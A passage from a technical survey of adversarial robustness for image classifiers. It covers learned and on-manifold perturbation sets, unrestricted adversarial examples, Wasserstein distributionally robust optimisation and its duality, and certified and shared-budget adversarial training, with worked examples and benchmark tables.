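1. Take a batch of labelled images and draw a random code for each.
2. Generate the altered images and compute the classifier's loss on them, keeping the original labels.
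3. Repeat with new codes, k times in all, and keep the codes that gave the batch its highest loss.
4. Update the classifier on both the original images and the altered ones from step 3.

A second version replaces the random draws with gradient ascent on the code, as PGD does with pixels.

Robey tested these methods on a dataset of street signs with snow levels from 0 (none) to 5 (heaviest). The generator learned to turn level 0 into level 1, and the classifiers trained only on those two levels. The table shows accuracy, in per cent, on heavier snow.

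| Training | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 | Level 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 88.0 | 83.2 | 72.0 | 52.8 |
| Adversarial, epsilon-ball | 88.4 | 83.9 | 73.3 | 56.1 |
| One random code (k = 1) | 89.6 | 85.2 | 76.0 | 68.4 |
| Hardest of ten random codes (k = 10) | 90.2 | 85.6 | 76.8 | 68.4 |
| Gradient ascent on the code | 89.4 | 83.9 | 72.6 | 58.3 |

In the heaviest snow, the generator improved accuracy by more than 15 points over ordinary training. The epsilon-ball network may be a weak baseline, because its budget of 0.3 is about ten times the usual one for photographs. Surprisingly, the worst-case search contributed almost nothing. The version with k = 1, which does no search, did as well at level 5 as the version trained on the hardest of ten codes, and much better than gradient ascent. Robey suggests that varied examples may matter more than difficult ones. The result therefore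 supports choosing a realistic perturbation set much more strongly than it supports training on the worst member of that set.

Robey restricts the method to generators assumed to preserve the label, but nobody checked the labels of the generated signs. The assumption is reasonable for light snow on a street sign, but a generator that draws heavy snow could cover the symbol that identifies the sign. Step 2 would then train the classifier to identify the sign from an image that doesn't show its symbol.

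### Changes that stay within the data

Most arrangements of pixels look like static. The data manifold is the tiny subset of images that the process behind the data can produce, such as all possible images of handwritten digits. Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2018) asked in *Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization* whether adversarial examples belong to this set.

They first measured how far ordinary adversarial examples lie from the manifold. For one dataset, they made images of the letters A to J by rotating, stretching and shifting characters from 1,000 fonts, so they knew exactly which images the process could produce. The closest of these to an adversarial example was almost always the image the attack had started from, which means the attack had moved almost perpendicular to the manifold. A cruder test on handwritten characters gave the same result.

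An on-manifold adversarial example for an image x with label y is an altered version x′ that the classifier gets wrong although, under the true data distribution,

p(y | x′) > p(y′ | x′) for every other label y′.

In other words, y must still be the most probable label for the altered image. Nobody knows the true probabilities for real images, so Stutz and colleagues trained a separate generator for each class, since a generator trained only on fives should draw only fives. They then let the attacker change the latent code by at most 0.3 in each coordinate. The attacks they found made visible, sensible changes, such as removing the tail of an 8 or the collar of a pullover, and were much harder to find than ordinary attacks.

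Training one generator per class is only a partial safeguard. Stutz and colleagues acknowledge that their generators are approximate and sometimes produce images that are not strictly on the manifold, including a misshapen A. Kindermans and Staats (2022), in *When adversarial examples are excusable*, add that the approach treats the classes as separate, although some handwritten 1s and 7s are indistinguishable. A generator trained only on 7s can still produce an image that most people would call a 1.

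Kindermans and Staats avoided the problem by inventing a task in which a program can compute the right answer. Each image is 60 by 60 pixels and shows a single curve, and the classifier must say whether the curve crosses itself. A latent code determines 100 points along the curve, and geometry software checks whether the line through them crosses itself. After every attack on the code, the program recomputes the label, so an attack counts only if the classifier is wrong about the new curve.

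A network trained on 66 million of these images classified 98.75% of test images correctly. A barely noticeable attack on the pixels, with an ℓ2 size of 0.15, reduced accuracy to 12.86%. When the attack instead changed the latent code, which kept the images on the manifold, accuracy was at least 94.8% at all nine strengths tested.

The remaining errors also lay closer, on average, to the true boundary between the classes than typical images did, and many looked ambiguous to people. The pixel attacks, by contrast, succeeded on almost any curve, even when the crossing was obvious.

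In a second experiment, Kindermans and Staats enlarged the manifold instead of restricting the attacker. They added random noise with a typical ℓ2 size of 4.8 to the training images, so that a change of size 0.15 no longer took an image outside the training distribution. Accuracy under the pixel attack rose from 12.86% to 92.84%.

These experiments show that a network can learn a difficult visual task almost perfectly on its own data and still fail on images just outside that data, and that leaving the manifold can account for most adversarial errors in at least one task. Photographs differ from this task in important ways. Nobody has an exact generator for them, and lens blur or compression marks make it hard to say which images belong to the manifold. Their labels can be ambiguous, as with an ImageNet picture of a dog beside a pile of cherries. The curve classifier also had about 55 times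 as many training images as ImageNet, and with only about 33,000 images its ordinary accuracy was 89.35%.

The noise defence may not carry over either. When Kindermans and Staats doubled the images' width and height and the ℓ2 size of the attack, accuracy fell to 88.52%. Earlier work had found noise training much less effective on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. Kindermans and Staats expect networks trained on even a larger and cleaner ImageNet to remain vulnerable to adversarial examples.

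An attacker has no reason to stay on the manifold. Some defences try to pull each input back onto a learned manifold before classifying it, but attackers have defeated them. Kindermans and Staats attribute these failures to the difficulty of learning a good manifold rather than to the idea itself.

### Any image with the right meaning

In *Unrestricted Adversarial Examples*, Brown, Carlini and colleagues (2018) dropped the limit on how much an image may be changed and set up a contest on a dataset of birds and bicycles. An unrestricted adversarial example is any image that people label one way and the classifier another. Because people judge the label directly, the definition needs no distance measure, generator or manifold. But adversarial training needs new altered images at every step, faster than people could label them.

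Feature-level attacks use this freedom to alter a recognisable object or texture in the scene, a feature in the data sense, instead of adjusting individual pixels. Wong and Kolter cite glasses that defeat face recognition, graffiti on traffic signs and textures on 3D-printed objects. Another example is an adversarial patch, a conspicuous block of pattern placed in the picture. Laidlaw and colleagues count patches as unrestricted but not as perceptual, because anyone can see them. These attacks rely on a human judgement that the alteration is irrelevant, which is easier to accept for a pair of glasses than for graffiti that covers most of a sign.

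More recent attacks need no original image at all. Hu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Semantic-constrained Adversarial Example with Instruction Uncertainty Reduction*, start from a written instruction T and look for an image x such that

x ∈ S(T) and M(x) ∈ A(T)

Here S(T) is the set of images that match the instruction's meaning, M is the model under attack, and A(T) is the set of answers that conflict with that meaning. For the instruction "Realistic image of boat, specifically, canoe", the attack succeeds only if the image shows a canoe and the model's answer is not any kind of boat.

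Broader categories such as "boat" prevent trivial mistakes, such as confusing a great white shark with a tiger shark, from counting as successful attacks. Hu and colleagues report that attacks designed against one network and tested on six succeeded 62.0% of the time under the standard ImageNet labels and 47.9% under the broader ones.

The definition gives no way to tell whether an image belongs to S(T). A second model, such as CLIP, which matches images with text, could check this, but Hu and colleagues point out that the evaluation would then be reliable only where that model is robust. Instead, they make the generator also produce a harmless image close to the adversarial one. An attack counts only if the target model labels the harmless image correctly and the adversarial one wrongly. Separate scores measure how similar the two images are.

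This check relies on the harmless image, rather than another model, to establish what the adversarial image shows. That works only if the label cannot change over the distance between the two images, which the epsilon-ball also assumes. One of the two similarity scores is LPIPS, so part of the check again depends on a network's activations. The method also assumes that the generator isn't optimized to exploit the check.

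Their experiments with 3D objects show why attack results need to be compared with results on the harmless version. A standard network recognised only 2.8% of the adversarial objects in rendered videos, but it also recognised only 21.5% of the objects that the generator made without any attack. The attack therefore explains only part of the failure. Either many of the objects were poor likenesses or the network coped badly with rendered scenes.

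### One photograph under each definition

The table covers four changes to a photograph of a stop sign on a sunny street with trees behind it: moving the picture by one pixel, adding faint noise tuned to fool a classifier, adding snow, and replacing the trees with a brick wall. People still see a stop sign in all four versions. The table shows which changes each definition allows.

| Perturbation set | One-pixel shift | Faint noise | Added snow | New background |
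|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epsilon-ball (ℓ∞, 8/255) | No | Yes | No | No |
| Neural perceptual set | Probably | Usually | No | No |
| Generator trained on snow | No | No | Yes | No |
| Data manifold | Yes | Probably not | If the data include snow | If the data include such scenes |
| Unrestricted | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Instruction: "a stop sign on a sunny day" | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |

It is uncertain whether the perceptual set includes the shift. People would hardly notice it, but LPIPS compares activations position by position and may measure a larger change than they see. The noise might also lie on the manifold, since real cameras produce noise, but noise tuned to a classifier is unlikely to resemble it.

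Combining several narrow sets would cover more of the attacks in the table, but a network trained on many kinds of attack is usually weaker against each kind than a network trained on that kind alone. On CIFAR-10, Laidlaw and colleagues trained a network on the worst of several attacks for each image. Its accuracy against ℓ∞ attacks was 25.7%, compared with 49.0% for a network trained only on ℓ∞ attacks.

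## Adversarial examples as a worst-case change of distribution

Each perturbation set in the previous section belongs to a single image and contains what that image may become. A distribution shift changes the whole collection of images, so its worst case has to be taken over a set of distributions. Distributionally robust optimisation trains a model against such a set by solving

min over θ of [ max over Q in U of E_Q[L(θ, x, y)] ]

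Here Q is a distribution over labelled images, E_Q is the average over that distribution, and U is the set of distributions on which the model should do well, usually a neighbourhood of the training distribution P. (Throughout, "max" includes a value that can be approached but not reached.) We can picture an attacker who studies the trained model and then picks the Q in U on which it does worst. If U contains only P, the objective is that of ordinary training. Sinha, Namkoong and Duchi (2017), in *Certifying Some Distributional Robustness with Principled Adversarial Training*, give both adversarial attacks and changes of domain as reasons for wanting a model that does well across U.

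### Reweighting, mixing and moving

The objective means little until someone chooses U. One choice lets the attacker change how often each image occurs. An f-divergence measures the size of such a change as

D_f(Q‖P) = E_P[ f(q/p) ]

where q/p is how many times more often an image occurs under Q than under P, and f is a convex function with f(1) = 0. Taking f(t) = t log t gives the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. For example, if a classifier gets 10 of 100 images wrong, an attacker who doubles the weight of those ten raises the error from 10% to 20%, at a KL divergence of about 0.044.

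When the loss counts errors, worst-case reweighting ranks classifiers in the same order as ordinary error, because a classifier with more errors before the reweighting also has more after it. Ho-Nguyen and Wright (2020), in *Adversarial Classification via Distributional Robustness with Wasserstein Ambiguity*, cite earlier work showing that training against an f-divergence ball therefore produces the same classifiers as minimising ordinary error.

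Group distributionally robust optimisation (group DRO) restricts the attacker to mixtures of known groups, such as the four combinations of bird and background in Waterbirds. The loss on a mixture is a weighted average of the group losses, so it is highest when all the weight is on the worst group. The inner maximum is therefore the largest group loss, which Sagawa and colleagues used as their training objective. Group DRO allows very large shifts, but only between groups identified in advance.

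No distribution in either kind of set can produce an image that P could not. If Q gives any weight to such an image, the f-divergence is infinite, and a mixture of groups contains only what the groups contain. In practice P is a finite list of training images, so both attackers can only reweight those images. Adversarial examples are new images, so Birrell and Shen (2026) conclude in *Statistical Guarantees for Distributionally Robust Optimization with Optimal Transport and OT-Regularized Divergences* that reweighting alone cannot represent adversarial attacks. A Wasserstein ball can represent them because its attacker can move probability mass to new images, within a limit that depends on how far the mass moves.

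### The cost of turning one distribution into another

A coupling of P and Q is a plan for turning one into the other. Formally, it is a joint distribution π over pairs (z, z′) in which z follows P and z′ follows Q. The Wasserstein distance of order p is the cost of the cheapest plan:

W_p(P, Q) = ( min over couplings π of E_π[ d(z, z′)^p ] )^(1/p)

Suppose P has half its mass at 0 and half at 10 on a line, while Q has half at 1 and half at 10. One plan sends the mass at 0 to 10 and the mass at 10 to 1, an average distance of 9.5. The plan with the smallest average distance moves the mass at 0 to 1 and leaves the mass at 10 in place. Its average distance, 0.5, is the order-1 distance. The order-2 distance is √0.5, about 0.71. At order infinity, only the longest move counts (ignoring moves of probability zero), so the distance is 1.

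*Non-Asymptotic Bounds for Adversarial Excess Risk under Misspecified Models* (2023) notes that the distance never falls as the order rises. At a given radius, the order-infinity ball therefore lies inside every finite-order ball, so an attacker limited to a finite-order ball can do at least as much damage as one limited to the order-infinity ball.

For labelled images, z is a pair (x, y). The usual choice of d is the pixel distance ‖x − x′‖ if the two labels agree and infinity if they don't. The attacker can then alter images but not labels, so the class frequencies stay fixed.

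### The epsilon-ball as a special case

Adversarial risk is the average loss when an attacker replaces every image with the worst one in its epsilon-ball. Pydi and Jog (2022), in *The Many Faces of Adversarial Risk*, prove that it equals the worst average loss over a Wasserstein ball of order infinity with the same radius and with labels held fixed:

E_P[ max over ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε of L(θ, x′, y) ] = max over W_∞(P, Q) ≤ ε of E_Q[L(θ, x, y)]

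Suppose an attacker moves every image to the worst point in its epsilon-ball. No image moves further than ε, so the resulting distribution lies in the Wasserstein ball, and the right-hand side is at least as large as the left. Conversely, P can be turned into any Q in the Wasserstein ball without moving any mass further than ε. Each moved image therefore stays in the epsilon-ball of its original, and its loss is at most the highest in that ball. Averaging over the images shows that the left-hand side is at least as large as the right.

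The first half assumes that the worst points can be chosen so that they form a proper distribution. *Adversarial Risk Bounds via Function Transformation* (2018) gives a short proof of this for losses that are continuous or take finitely many values, which covers both cross-entropy on an ordinary network and a plain count of errors. Pydi and Jog's conditions are even weaker, since when images are lists of numbers and the distance is a norm, the loss only has to be measurable, as any loss used in practice will be.

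The second half assumes that some plan achieves the smallest possible longest move. Zhang, Yang and Gao (2022), in *A Simple and General Duality Proof for Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization*, give an example where no plan does. The data lie along the left edge of a square, the loss is 1 on the right edge and 0 elsewhere, and an artificial distance puts every point on the left slightly more than 101 from every point on the right. With a budget of 101, no point can reach the right edge, so the per-point loss is 0. But some plans move the data to the right edge with a longest move arbitrarily close to 101, so the distance between the two edges, taken as distributions, is exactly 101 and the distributional loss is 1. Zhang and colleagues prove that the two losses are equal when the distance is continuous and the space is complete and separable. Both conditions hold for pixel norms.

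Adversarial training in the epsilon-ball is therefore one instance of distributionally robust optimisation. This formulation keeps the ball's problem with labels, because an infinite cost for changing a label doesn't guarantee that the old label stays correct. Pydi and Jog note that, on this definition, even the best possible classifier can have an adversarial risk above zero, and that the risk can be zero only if the classes are at least 2ε apart.

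They also give the lowest adversarial error that any classifier can reach. For two equally common classes it is ½(1 − D), where D is the smallest share of one class's probability mass that any transport plan must move more than 2ε to turn that class into the other. Suppose the best plan pairs a tenth of the 1s with 7s less than 2ε away. An attacker can move both members of each pair to their midpoint, where any classifier must get one of them wrong. D is then 0.9, so no classifier can have an adversarial error below 5%.

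### Four points and one budget

At a finite order, the attacker shares one budget across all the images instead of having a separate budget for each. Suppose a classifier correctly labels four equally common images that lie at distances 0.1, 0.4, 1 and 2 from its decision boundary. The budget is 0.3, and reaching the boundary counts as an error. If the attacker can move each image by at most 0.3, only the nearest one can reach the boundary, so the error is 25%.

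At order 1, the average distance moved must be at most 0.3. Each image has a quarter of the mass, so moving the nearest one to the boundary uses 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.025 of this 0.3, and moving the next uses 0.25 × 0.4 = 0.1. That leaves 0.175. Moving the whole of the third image would use 0.25, so the attacker can move only 70% of it, which is 17.5% of the total mass. The error is 25% + 25% + 17.5% = 67.5%.

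At order 2, the average squared distance must be at most 0.3² = 0.09. Moving the first two images to the boundary uses 0.0025 and 0.04 of this. The remaining 0.0475 is enough to move 4.75% of the total mass from the third image, so the error is 54.75%. The table gives the share of the total mass, in per cent, that each attacker moves to the boundary.

| Attacker | Distance 0.1 | Distance 0.4 | Distance 1 | Distance 2 | Error |
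|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Order 1 | 25 | 25 | 17.5 | 0 | 67.5 |
| Order 2 | 25 | 25 | 4.75 | 0 | 54.75 |
| Order 10 | 25 | 5.6 | 0 | 0 | 30.6 |
| Order infinity (per point) | 25 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 25 |

Each point here stands for a quarter of all the images the model will receive, so splitting a point means altering some of those images and leaving the others alone. Ho-Nguyen and Wright show that the attacker's best strategy is to start with the nearest points. This is the solution to the fractional knapsack problem, in which someone fills a bag with the items that have the most value for their weight and may cut the last one to fit. An attacker who could only reweight these four images would cause no errors, because the classifier gets all of them right.

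The order-1 attacker moves part of the third image by 1, more than three times the budget. An ε small enough to preserve every label within the epsilon-ball may therefore be too large as an average budget, because the attacker can move some images much further than the average.

Sharing the budget also changes which classifier is best. With a limit of 0.02 per image, the classifier in the example makes no errors, and neither does one whose nearest image is 0.2 from the boundary. With an average budget of 0.02 at order 1, their error rates are 20% and 10%. Ho-Nguyen and Wright prove that, for small enough budgets on a finite dataset, the shared-budget objective selects the classifier with the largest margin (the distance from the boundary to the nearest correctly classified point) among those with the fewest ordinary errors. Under the per-point objective, those classifiers all score the same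 once their margins exceed ε.

The effect is large in real networks. Bai, Jiang and colleagues (2023), in *Wasserstein distributional robustness of neural networks*, attacked CIFAR-10 networks from RobustBench under both rules. With ℓ∞ changes and a budget of 8/255, average accuracy was 57.66% under AutoAttack, which gives each image its own budget, and 45.46% under an order-2 attack, which shares the budget across images. With ℓ2 changes and a budget of 0.5, the figures were 75.78% and 61.69%. The shared-budget attack was this strong only when its loss ignored images the network already misclassified. With cross-entropy loss, it left ℓ∞ accuracy at 61.32%, higher than under AutoAttack. A better attack might lower the shared-budget figures further.

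Bai and colleagues also work out how much sharing the budget across images helps the attacker when the budget is small. With a separate budget ε for each image, the average loss rises by about ε times the average size of the gradient with respect to the image. With a shared budget at order 2, it rises by about ε times the root mean square of those sizes. If two images have gradients of size 1 and 7, the average is 4 and the root mean square is 5, so sharing makes the increase in loss 25% larger. If all the gradients are the same size, sharing doesn't help.

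How much an attacker can raise the average loss also depends on the loss function. For linear regression with squared error, Stefansson, Vävinggren and Ribeiro (2026), in *Distributionally robust linear regression through the lens of adversarial training*, prove that when the order p is at least 2, a Wasserstein ball amounts to a separate allowance for each training example, with a limit on the average of the allowances raised to the power p. Below order 2, the worst-case loss is infinite. At order 1, an attacker with budget b can move a share s of the mass by b/s, which keeps the average distance at b. The squared error on that share grows roughly as (b/s)², so its contribution to the average grows as b²/s, without limit as s shrinks. A count of classification errors stays bounded because each image contributes at most one error.

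### A price for moving each image

Searching over all distributions of images directly would be hopeless. A duality formula replaces the search with a separate problem for each image, linked by a single number γ:

max over W_c(P, Q) ≤ ρ of E_Q[L(θ, x, y)] = min over γ ≥ 0 of { γρ + E_P[ max over x′ of ( L(θ, x′, y) − γ · c(x, x′) ) ] }

Here c(x, x′) is the cost of moving x to x′, W_c is the average cost of the cheapest plan, and ρ is the budget. For a Wasserstein ball of finite order p and radius ε, c is the distance to the power p and ρ is ε^p. The formula can be derived in five steps:

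1. Fix any price γ ≥ 0 and any plan whose average cost K is within the budget. Since ρ − K is not negative, adding γ(ρ − K) to the plan's average loss cannot lower it. The average loss is therefore at most γρ plus the average of L − γc.
2. For each image, L − γc is at most its maximum over all x′. The average loss is therefore at most γρ plus the mean of these maxima, which no longer depends on the plan.
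3. This bound holds for every plan within the budget and every γ, so the worst-case loss is at most the right-hand side of the formula.
4. To show that the two sides are equal, let V(ρ) be the worst-case loss with budget ρ. An attacker can use one plan for half the mass and another for the other half, which averages both their costs and their losses. V is therefore concave, meaning that its graph never bends upwards. If V is finite, then at any ρ above zero some straight line touches the graph and stays on or above it everywhere else. Let γ be the slope of that line.
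5. Now imagine an attacker with no budget who pays γ per unit of cost. Because the graph stays on or below the line, no level of spending gives this attacker a better net result than ρ, which gives V(ρ) − γρ. But this attacker can choose the best move for each image separately, so the net result is also the mean of the maxima in step 2. Setting the two equal gives the formula.

Zhang and colleagues give essentially this proof and show that it works for any cost function, as long as the best moves for individual images can be combined into one plan. That condition holds for Wasserstein distances of finite order in ordinary settings. *Distributionally Robust Stochastic Optimization with Wasserstein Distance* (2016) reaches the same result by constructing a worst-case distribution.

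In the four-point example, the best value of γ is 1. The attacker gains 1 for causing an error, minus the distance the image moves at order 1 or the squared distance at order 2. At order 1, the net gains from the four images are 0.9, 0.6, 0 and 0, the last because the attacker leaves that image alone. Their mean is 0.375, and adding γρ = 0.3 gives 0.675, the error found before. At order 2, the net gains are 0.99, 0.84, 0 and 0. Their mean is 0.4575, and adding γρ² = 0.09 gives 0.5475.

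The penalty γ also explains why the attacker splits the third image. The penalty for moving it exactly equals the error gained, so the attacker does equally well whether or not it moves the image, and it moves as much of it as the budget allows. γ is also the rate at which the error rises when the budget grows slightly. Raising the order-1 budget from 0.3 to 0.31 raises the error by one percentage point, from 67.5% to 68.5%.

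At order infinity, step 4 fails, because combining two plans doesn't average their longest moves. The error in the example jumps from 25% to 50% when the allowance reaches 0.4, instead of rising steadily. *Fundamental Tradeoffs in Distributionally Adversarial Training* (Mehrabi, Javanmard and colleagues, 2021) covers both cases, with a penalty on movement for finite orders and a fixed limit on each move for order infinity. Sinha and colleagues base a training algorithm and a robustness certificate on the penalty version.

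### Everything depends on the cost function

The epsilon-ball can also be written as a cost that is zero for moves of up to ε and infinite for longer ones. Kim and Kwon (2026), in *Statistical Inference for Adversarial Training*, call this the most popular choice. Any attacker with a finite budget must then stay inside the ball. The same construction works for any perturbation set that contains the original image, including the perceptual and learned sets of the previous section. Distributionally robust optimisation covers all of these sets, so it gives no basis for choosing among them.

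The main objection to Wasserstein robustness as researchers usually practise it is that the transport cost is still a pixel distance. Suppose a thin haze adds 0.2 to every number in every CIFAR-10 image without pushing any above 1. The mean image shifts by the same amount, so no transport plan can do better than moving every image the full ℓ2 distance of 0.2 × √3072, or about 11.1. The usual ℓ2 budget is 0.5. With that budget, an order-1 attacker could add the haze to about one image in 22, and an order-2 attacker to about one in 490, but neither ball contains the distribution in which every image is hazy. New backgrounds and new cameras cause similar problems. As with the epsilon-ball, a radius large enough to include these shifts would also include changes that alter an image's true label.

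A small pixel ball around the training images may not contain the distribution they came from. Bai and colleagues use a bound on the distance between a sample and its source distribution. The bound shrinks as N^(−1/n), where N is the number of images and n is the number of pixel values. For CIFAR-10, increasing N from one to 50,000 reduces this factor by less than half a per cent.

Reweighting sets don't have this problem. Bai, He and colleagues (2025) point out in *Wasserstein Distributional Adversarial Training for Deep Neural Networks* that KL divergence doesn't depend on the metric chosen for images, while Wasserstein distance extends that metric's geometry to distributions. To make waterbirds on land more common, a reweighting attacker only has to give more weight to existing pictures, whereas an attacker in a pixel Wasserstein ball has to change the pixels of lakes into forests. If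 waterbirds as a whole become more common, the new distribution is infinitely far away in Wasserstein distance, because some labels would have to change and the usual transport cost of changing a label is infinite.

The natural reply is to change the movement cost, which the duality formula allows. Sinha and colleagues suggest an infinite cost for changes outside a small region of the image, which would model an attacker who can only place a sticker. Birrell and Shen study softer versions of the epsilon-ball, in which moves up to ε have zero cost and longer moves have a cost that increases with distance. They also analyse sets that let an attacker reweight the images before moving them. They report that earlier experiments found both changes improved adversarial training. Sets that allow reweighting could contain a shift towards a rare group together with small changes to its images, though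 haze would still have a high cost if the movement cost were based on pixels.

For haze to count as a small change, the cost function has to treat a clear street and a hazy one as similar. One way is to use a generator like those of Wong and Kolter or Robey, and define a cost function that increases with the amount of haze the generator adds and is infinite for any image it cannot produce. The resulting set includes hazy images by design, but excludes images from new cameras unless the generator has learned to produce those too.

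A cost defined on learned representations covers a broader range of shifts. One example is c(x, x′) = ‖φ(x) − φ(x′)‖², where φ(x) is a vector of activations from a trained network. If haze barely changes φ(x), a small budget covers hazy images, and the same might hold for images from a new camera. A low-dimensional representation also eases the sampling problem, because reducing n from 3,072 to 10 lowers the factor N^(−1/n) to about 0.34 at N = 50,000 images.

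However, such a cost shares the weakness of LPIPS, since φ may barely change when the correct label does. If φ produces nearly the same activations for a 30 and an 80 on a speed limit sign, the attacker can swap them at almost no cost. A distance between activations also generally lacks the strong convexity in pixel space that Sinha and colleagues assume for their guarantees. Before relying on such a cost, developers would need to check that it is low for realistic shifts and high for changes of label.

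## Training and certification against distributional attacks

The duality formula replaces a search over distributions with a separate search around each image, in which movement has a price γ. Sinha and colleagues turned this into a training method by fixing γ in advance and dropping the budget, which leaves the objective

min over θ of E_P[ max over x′ of ( L(θ, x′, y) − γ‖x′ − x‖² ) ]

The algorithm repeats three steps:

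1. Draw a training image x with its label y.
2. Starting from x, climb the gradient of L(θ, x′, y) − γ‖x′ − x‖² with respect to the pixels, holding the weights fixed. The experiments used 15 steps.
3. Update the weights to lower the loss at the point x′ where the climb ended.

This differs from PGD training only in step 2, which has no ball and no projection. An image may move any distance, as long as the loss rises by more than the penalty for moving. The budget, ρ̂, is computed after training rather than chosen beforehand. It is the average squared distance that this attack moves the training images when run on the finished network. Training takes five to ten times as long as ordinary training, about the same as other adversarial training.

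### How a high price simplifies the search

PGD may miss the worst point in an epsilon-ball because the loss has many peaks there. If the loss is smooth, a high enough γ removes all the peaks but one. A loss has smoothness constant K if its gradients at any two images differ by at most K times the distance between the images, so it can curve upwards at a rate of at most K in any direction. Subtracting γ‖x′ − x‖² lowers the curvature by 2γ everywhere, so any γ above K/2 is enough for the squared distance. Sinha and colleagues require γ to exceed K, which is enough for a whole family of costs.

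Above that threshold the inner problem is strongly concave, meaning it curves downwards at no less than a fixed rate in every direction. For example, sin x has a smoothness constant of 1, and sin x − γx² has a single peak when γ = 0.6 but more than a dozen when γ = 0.01. Under strong concavity, gradient ascent reduces its distance to the single peak by a constant factor at each step. Training then uses the true worst points, and Sinha and colleagues prove that training approaches a point where the gradient of the robust loss is zero, at the same rate as ordinary training. For a neural network, that point may be only a local optimum.

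The argument fails for ReLUs, which most image classifiers use. A ReLU outputs zero for a negative input and the input itself for a positive one, so its slope jumps from 0 to 1 at zero and no finite K exists. Two ReLUs can compute |x|, and |x| − γx² has two peaks, at 1/(2γ) and −1/(2γ). Raising γ brings them closer but never merges them. Sinha and colleagues prove that finding the worst point is NP-hard for ReLU networks. They instead use exponential linear units, which replace the kink with a smooth curve.

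Even for smooth networks, the guarantee covers only small to moderate shifts, because a penalty γ large enough to give the inner problem a single maximum also keeps the perturbed images close to the originals. With the squared distance, no image moves further than the size of its loss gradient divided by 2γ − K. Larger shifts require a lower γ, and once γ falls below K/2, the method is a heuristic like PGD. On MNIST, the inner problem was strongly concave for 98% of training images at the γ that Sinha and colleagues chose. When they halved γ, strong concavity failed for more than 10% of the images.

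Yang, Xiang and colleagues (2020), in *Certified Distributional Robustness on Smoothed Classifiers*, keep the ReLUs and add Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to the image. Averaging over the noise smooths the kinks in the loss. If the loss lies between 0 and M, the averaged loss has a smoothness constant of at most 2M/σ². But guaranteeing a single peak from this bound requires γ to be above M/σ², and an attacker who can gain at most M will then never move an image further than σ. To cover the usual CIFAR-10 budget of 0.5, σ would need to be more than 0.5, half the range of pixel values.

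### The certificate and its first tests

The certificate bounds the average loss on the population that the n training images came from, after any shift within budget ρ. With high probability, and for every ρ and γ at once,

max over W_c(P, Q) ≤ ρ of E_Q[L(θ, x, y)] ≤ γρ + (1/n) Σᵢ φ(xᵢ) + sampling error

Here φ(xᵢ) is the inner maximum for training image i, which step 2 can compute when γ is high enough. The bound is tightest at ρ = ρ̂. If the loss is cross-entropy, the bound also limits the error rate, because a wrong answer has a loss of at least log 2, or about 0.69. A worst-case loss of 0.1 therefore means an error rate of at most 14.4%.

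The weak part of the certificate is the sampling error, which shrinks as 1/√n but grows with the variety of functions the network could represent. Sinha and colleagues concede that it can be prohibitively large for deep networks. They leave it out when they plot the certificate, so the plotted curves are not guaranteed bounds for the population. The same formula needs no such term when applied to a set of test images, but the resulting certificate covers only shifts of those images.

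On MNIST, Sinha and colleagues compared their network with an ordinary one and with three trained on ℓ2 attacks of matching size. All five classified at least 99% of unaltered digits correctly. Their network made the fewest errors under small PGD attacks, but its advantage faded under larger ones. Networks trained on large ℓ∞ attacks did better than theirs against such attacks.

They also trained a program to balance a pole on a moving cart, using an attacker that shifts the system's next state towards a worse one and incurs a penalty for doing so. They then changed the physics. The table gives the average number of steps before failure, with a maximum of 400.

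| Environment | Ordinary training | Robust training |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 399.7 | 400.0 |
| Pole twice as heavy | 150.1 | 334.0 |
| Pole half as long | 245.2 | 400.0 |
| Gravity five times as strong | 189.8 | 398.5 |

This is good evidence that training on worst-case states can help with a shift that no attacker designed. But the program was a small table of values, not a neural network, and it was compared only with ordinary training, so another kind of adversarial training might have worked equally well.

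### Shared budgets on large networks

Fixing γ is awkward for a developer with a particular budget in mind, who can't know in advance which γ matches it. Bai, Jiang and colleagues introduced an attack in 2023 that starts from the budget instead. It moves each image by ε times the size of its gradient, divided by the root mean square of all the gradient sizes. In the previous section's example, where the gradients have sizes 1 and 7, the two images move by 0.2ε and 1.4ε, so the mean squared distance is exactly ε². The full attack takes twenty smaller steps of this kind.

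In 2025, Bai and colleagues trained networks against this attack. The root mean square depends on the whole training set and changes with every weight update, so they estimate it from a random tenth of the images and give each batch a share of the budget. The attack still uses the loss that ignores misclassified images. The weight update uses cross-entropy so that the network also learns from those images.

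They trained five robust CIFAR-10 networks from RobustBench for up to 20 further epochs (passes through the training images). The table shows accuracy in per cent before and after this training, under ℓ∞ changes with a radius of 8/255 and a shared budget of order 2.

| Data used for the original training | Unaltered images | Budget per image | Shared budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 only (2019 network) | 84.9 → 83.7 | 57.1 → 60.0 | 43.0 → 50.5 |
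| CIFAR-10 only (2024 network) | 86.5 → 85.4 | 60.1 → 62.1 | 43.8 → 53.4 |
| Extra photographs | 89.5 → 85.9 | 66.4 → 63.4 | 51.0 → 52.1 |
| 20 million synthetic images, 200 epochs | 92.2 → 88.9 | 70.9 → 68.7 | 53.2 → 58.0 |
| 20 million synthetic images, 2,400 epochs | 92.4 → 91.5 | 70.6 → 69.2 | 52.1 → 55.9 |

Before the extra training, sharing the budget lowered these networks' accuracy by 14 to 18 points at the same radius. The extra training recovered 1 to 10 points. It also lowered accuracy on unaltered images every time, and the three networks that had started with extra data lost some of their ordinary robust accuracy. The comparison lacks a control that received 20 more epochs of ordinary adversarial training, and the test used the same kind of attack as the training.

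That last point matters because the attack was far from the strongest possible. It moves the whole of each image to one new point, so it uses some of the budget on images that never reach the decision boundary. In *Wasserstein Robust Classification Error*, Le, Dao and colleagues (2025) first look for a nearby error point for as many images as possible. They move each image towards the most probable wrong labels until the network's prediction changes, then repeatedly halve the last step to find a closer error. They then use the budget where it causes the most errors, as in the knapsack problem of the previous section. The table gives the accuracy of three robust networks, again with ℓ∞ changes and a shared budget of order 2, at a radius of 8/255 (4/255 for ImageNet).

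| Dataset | Unaltered | AutoAttack (budget per image) | 2023 attack (shared) | New attack (shared) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 84.59 | 55.54 | 46.71 | 25.19 |
| CIFAR-100 | 65.45 | 27.68 | 14.52 | 4.09 |
| ImageNet | 52.92 | 25.26 | 15.26 | 2.65 |

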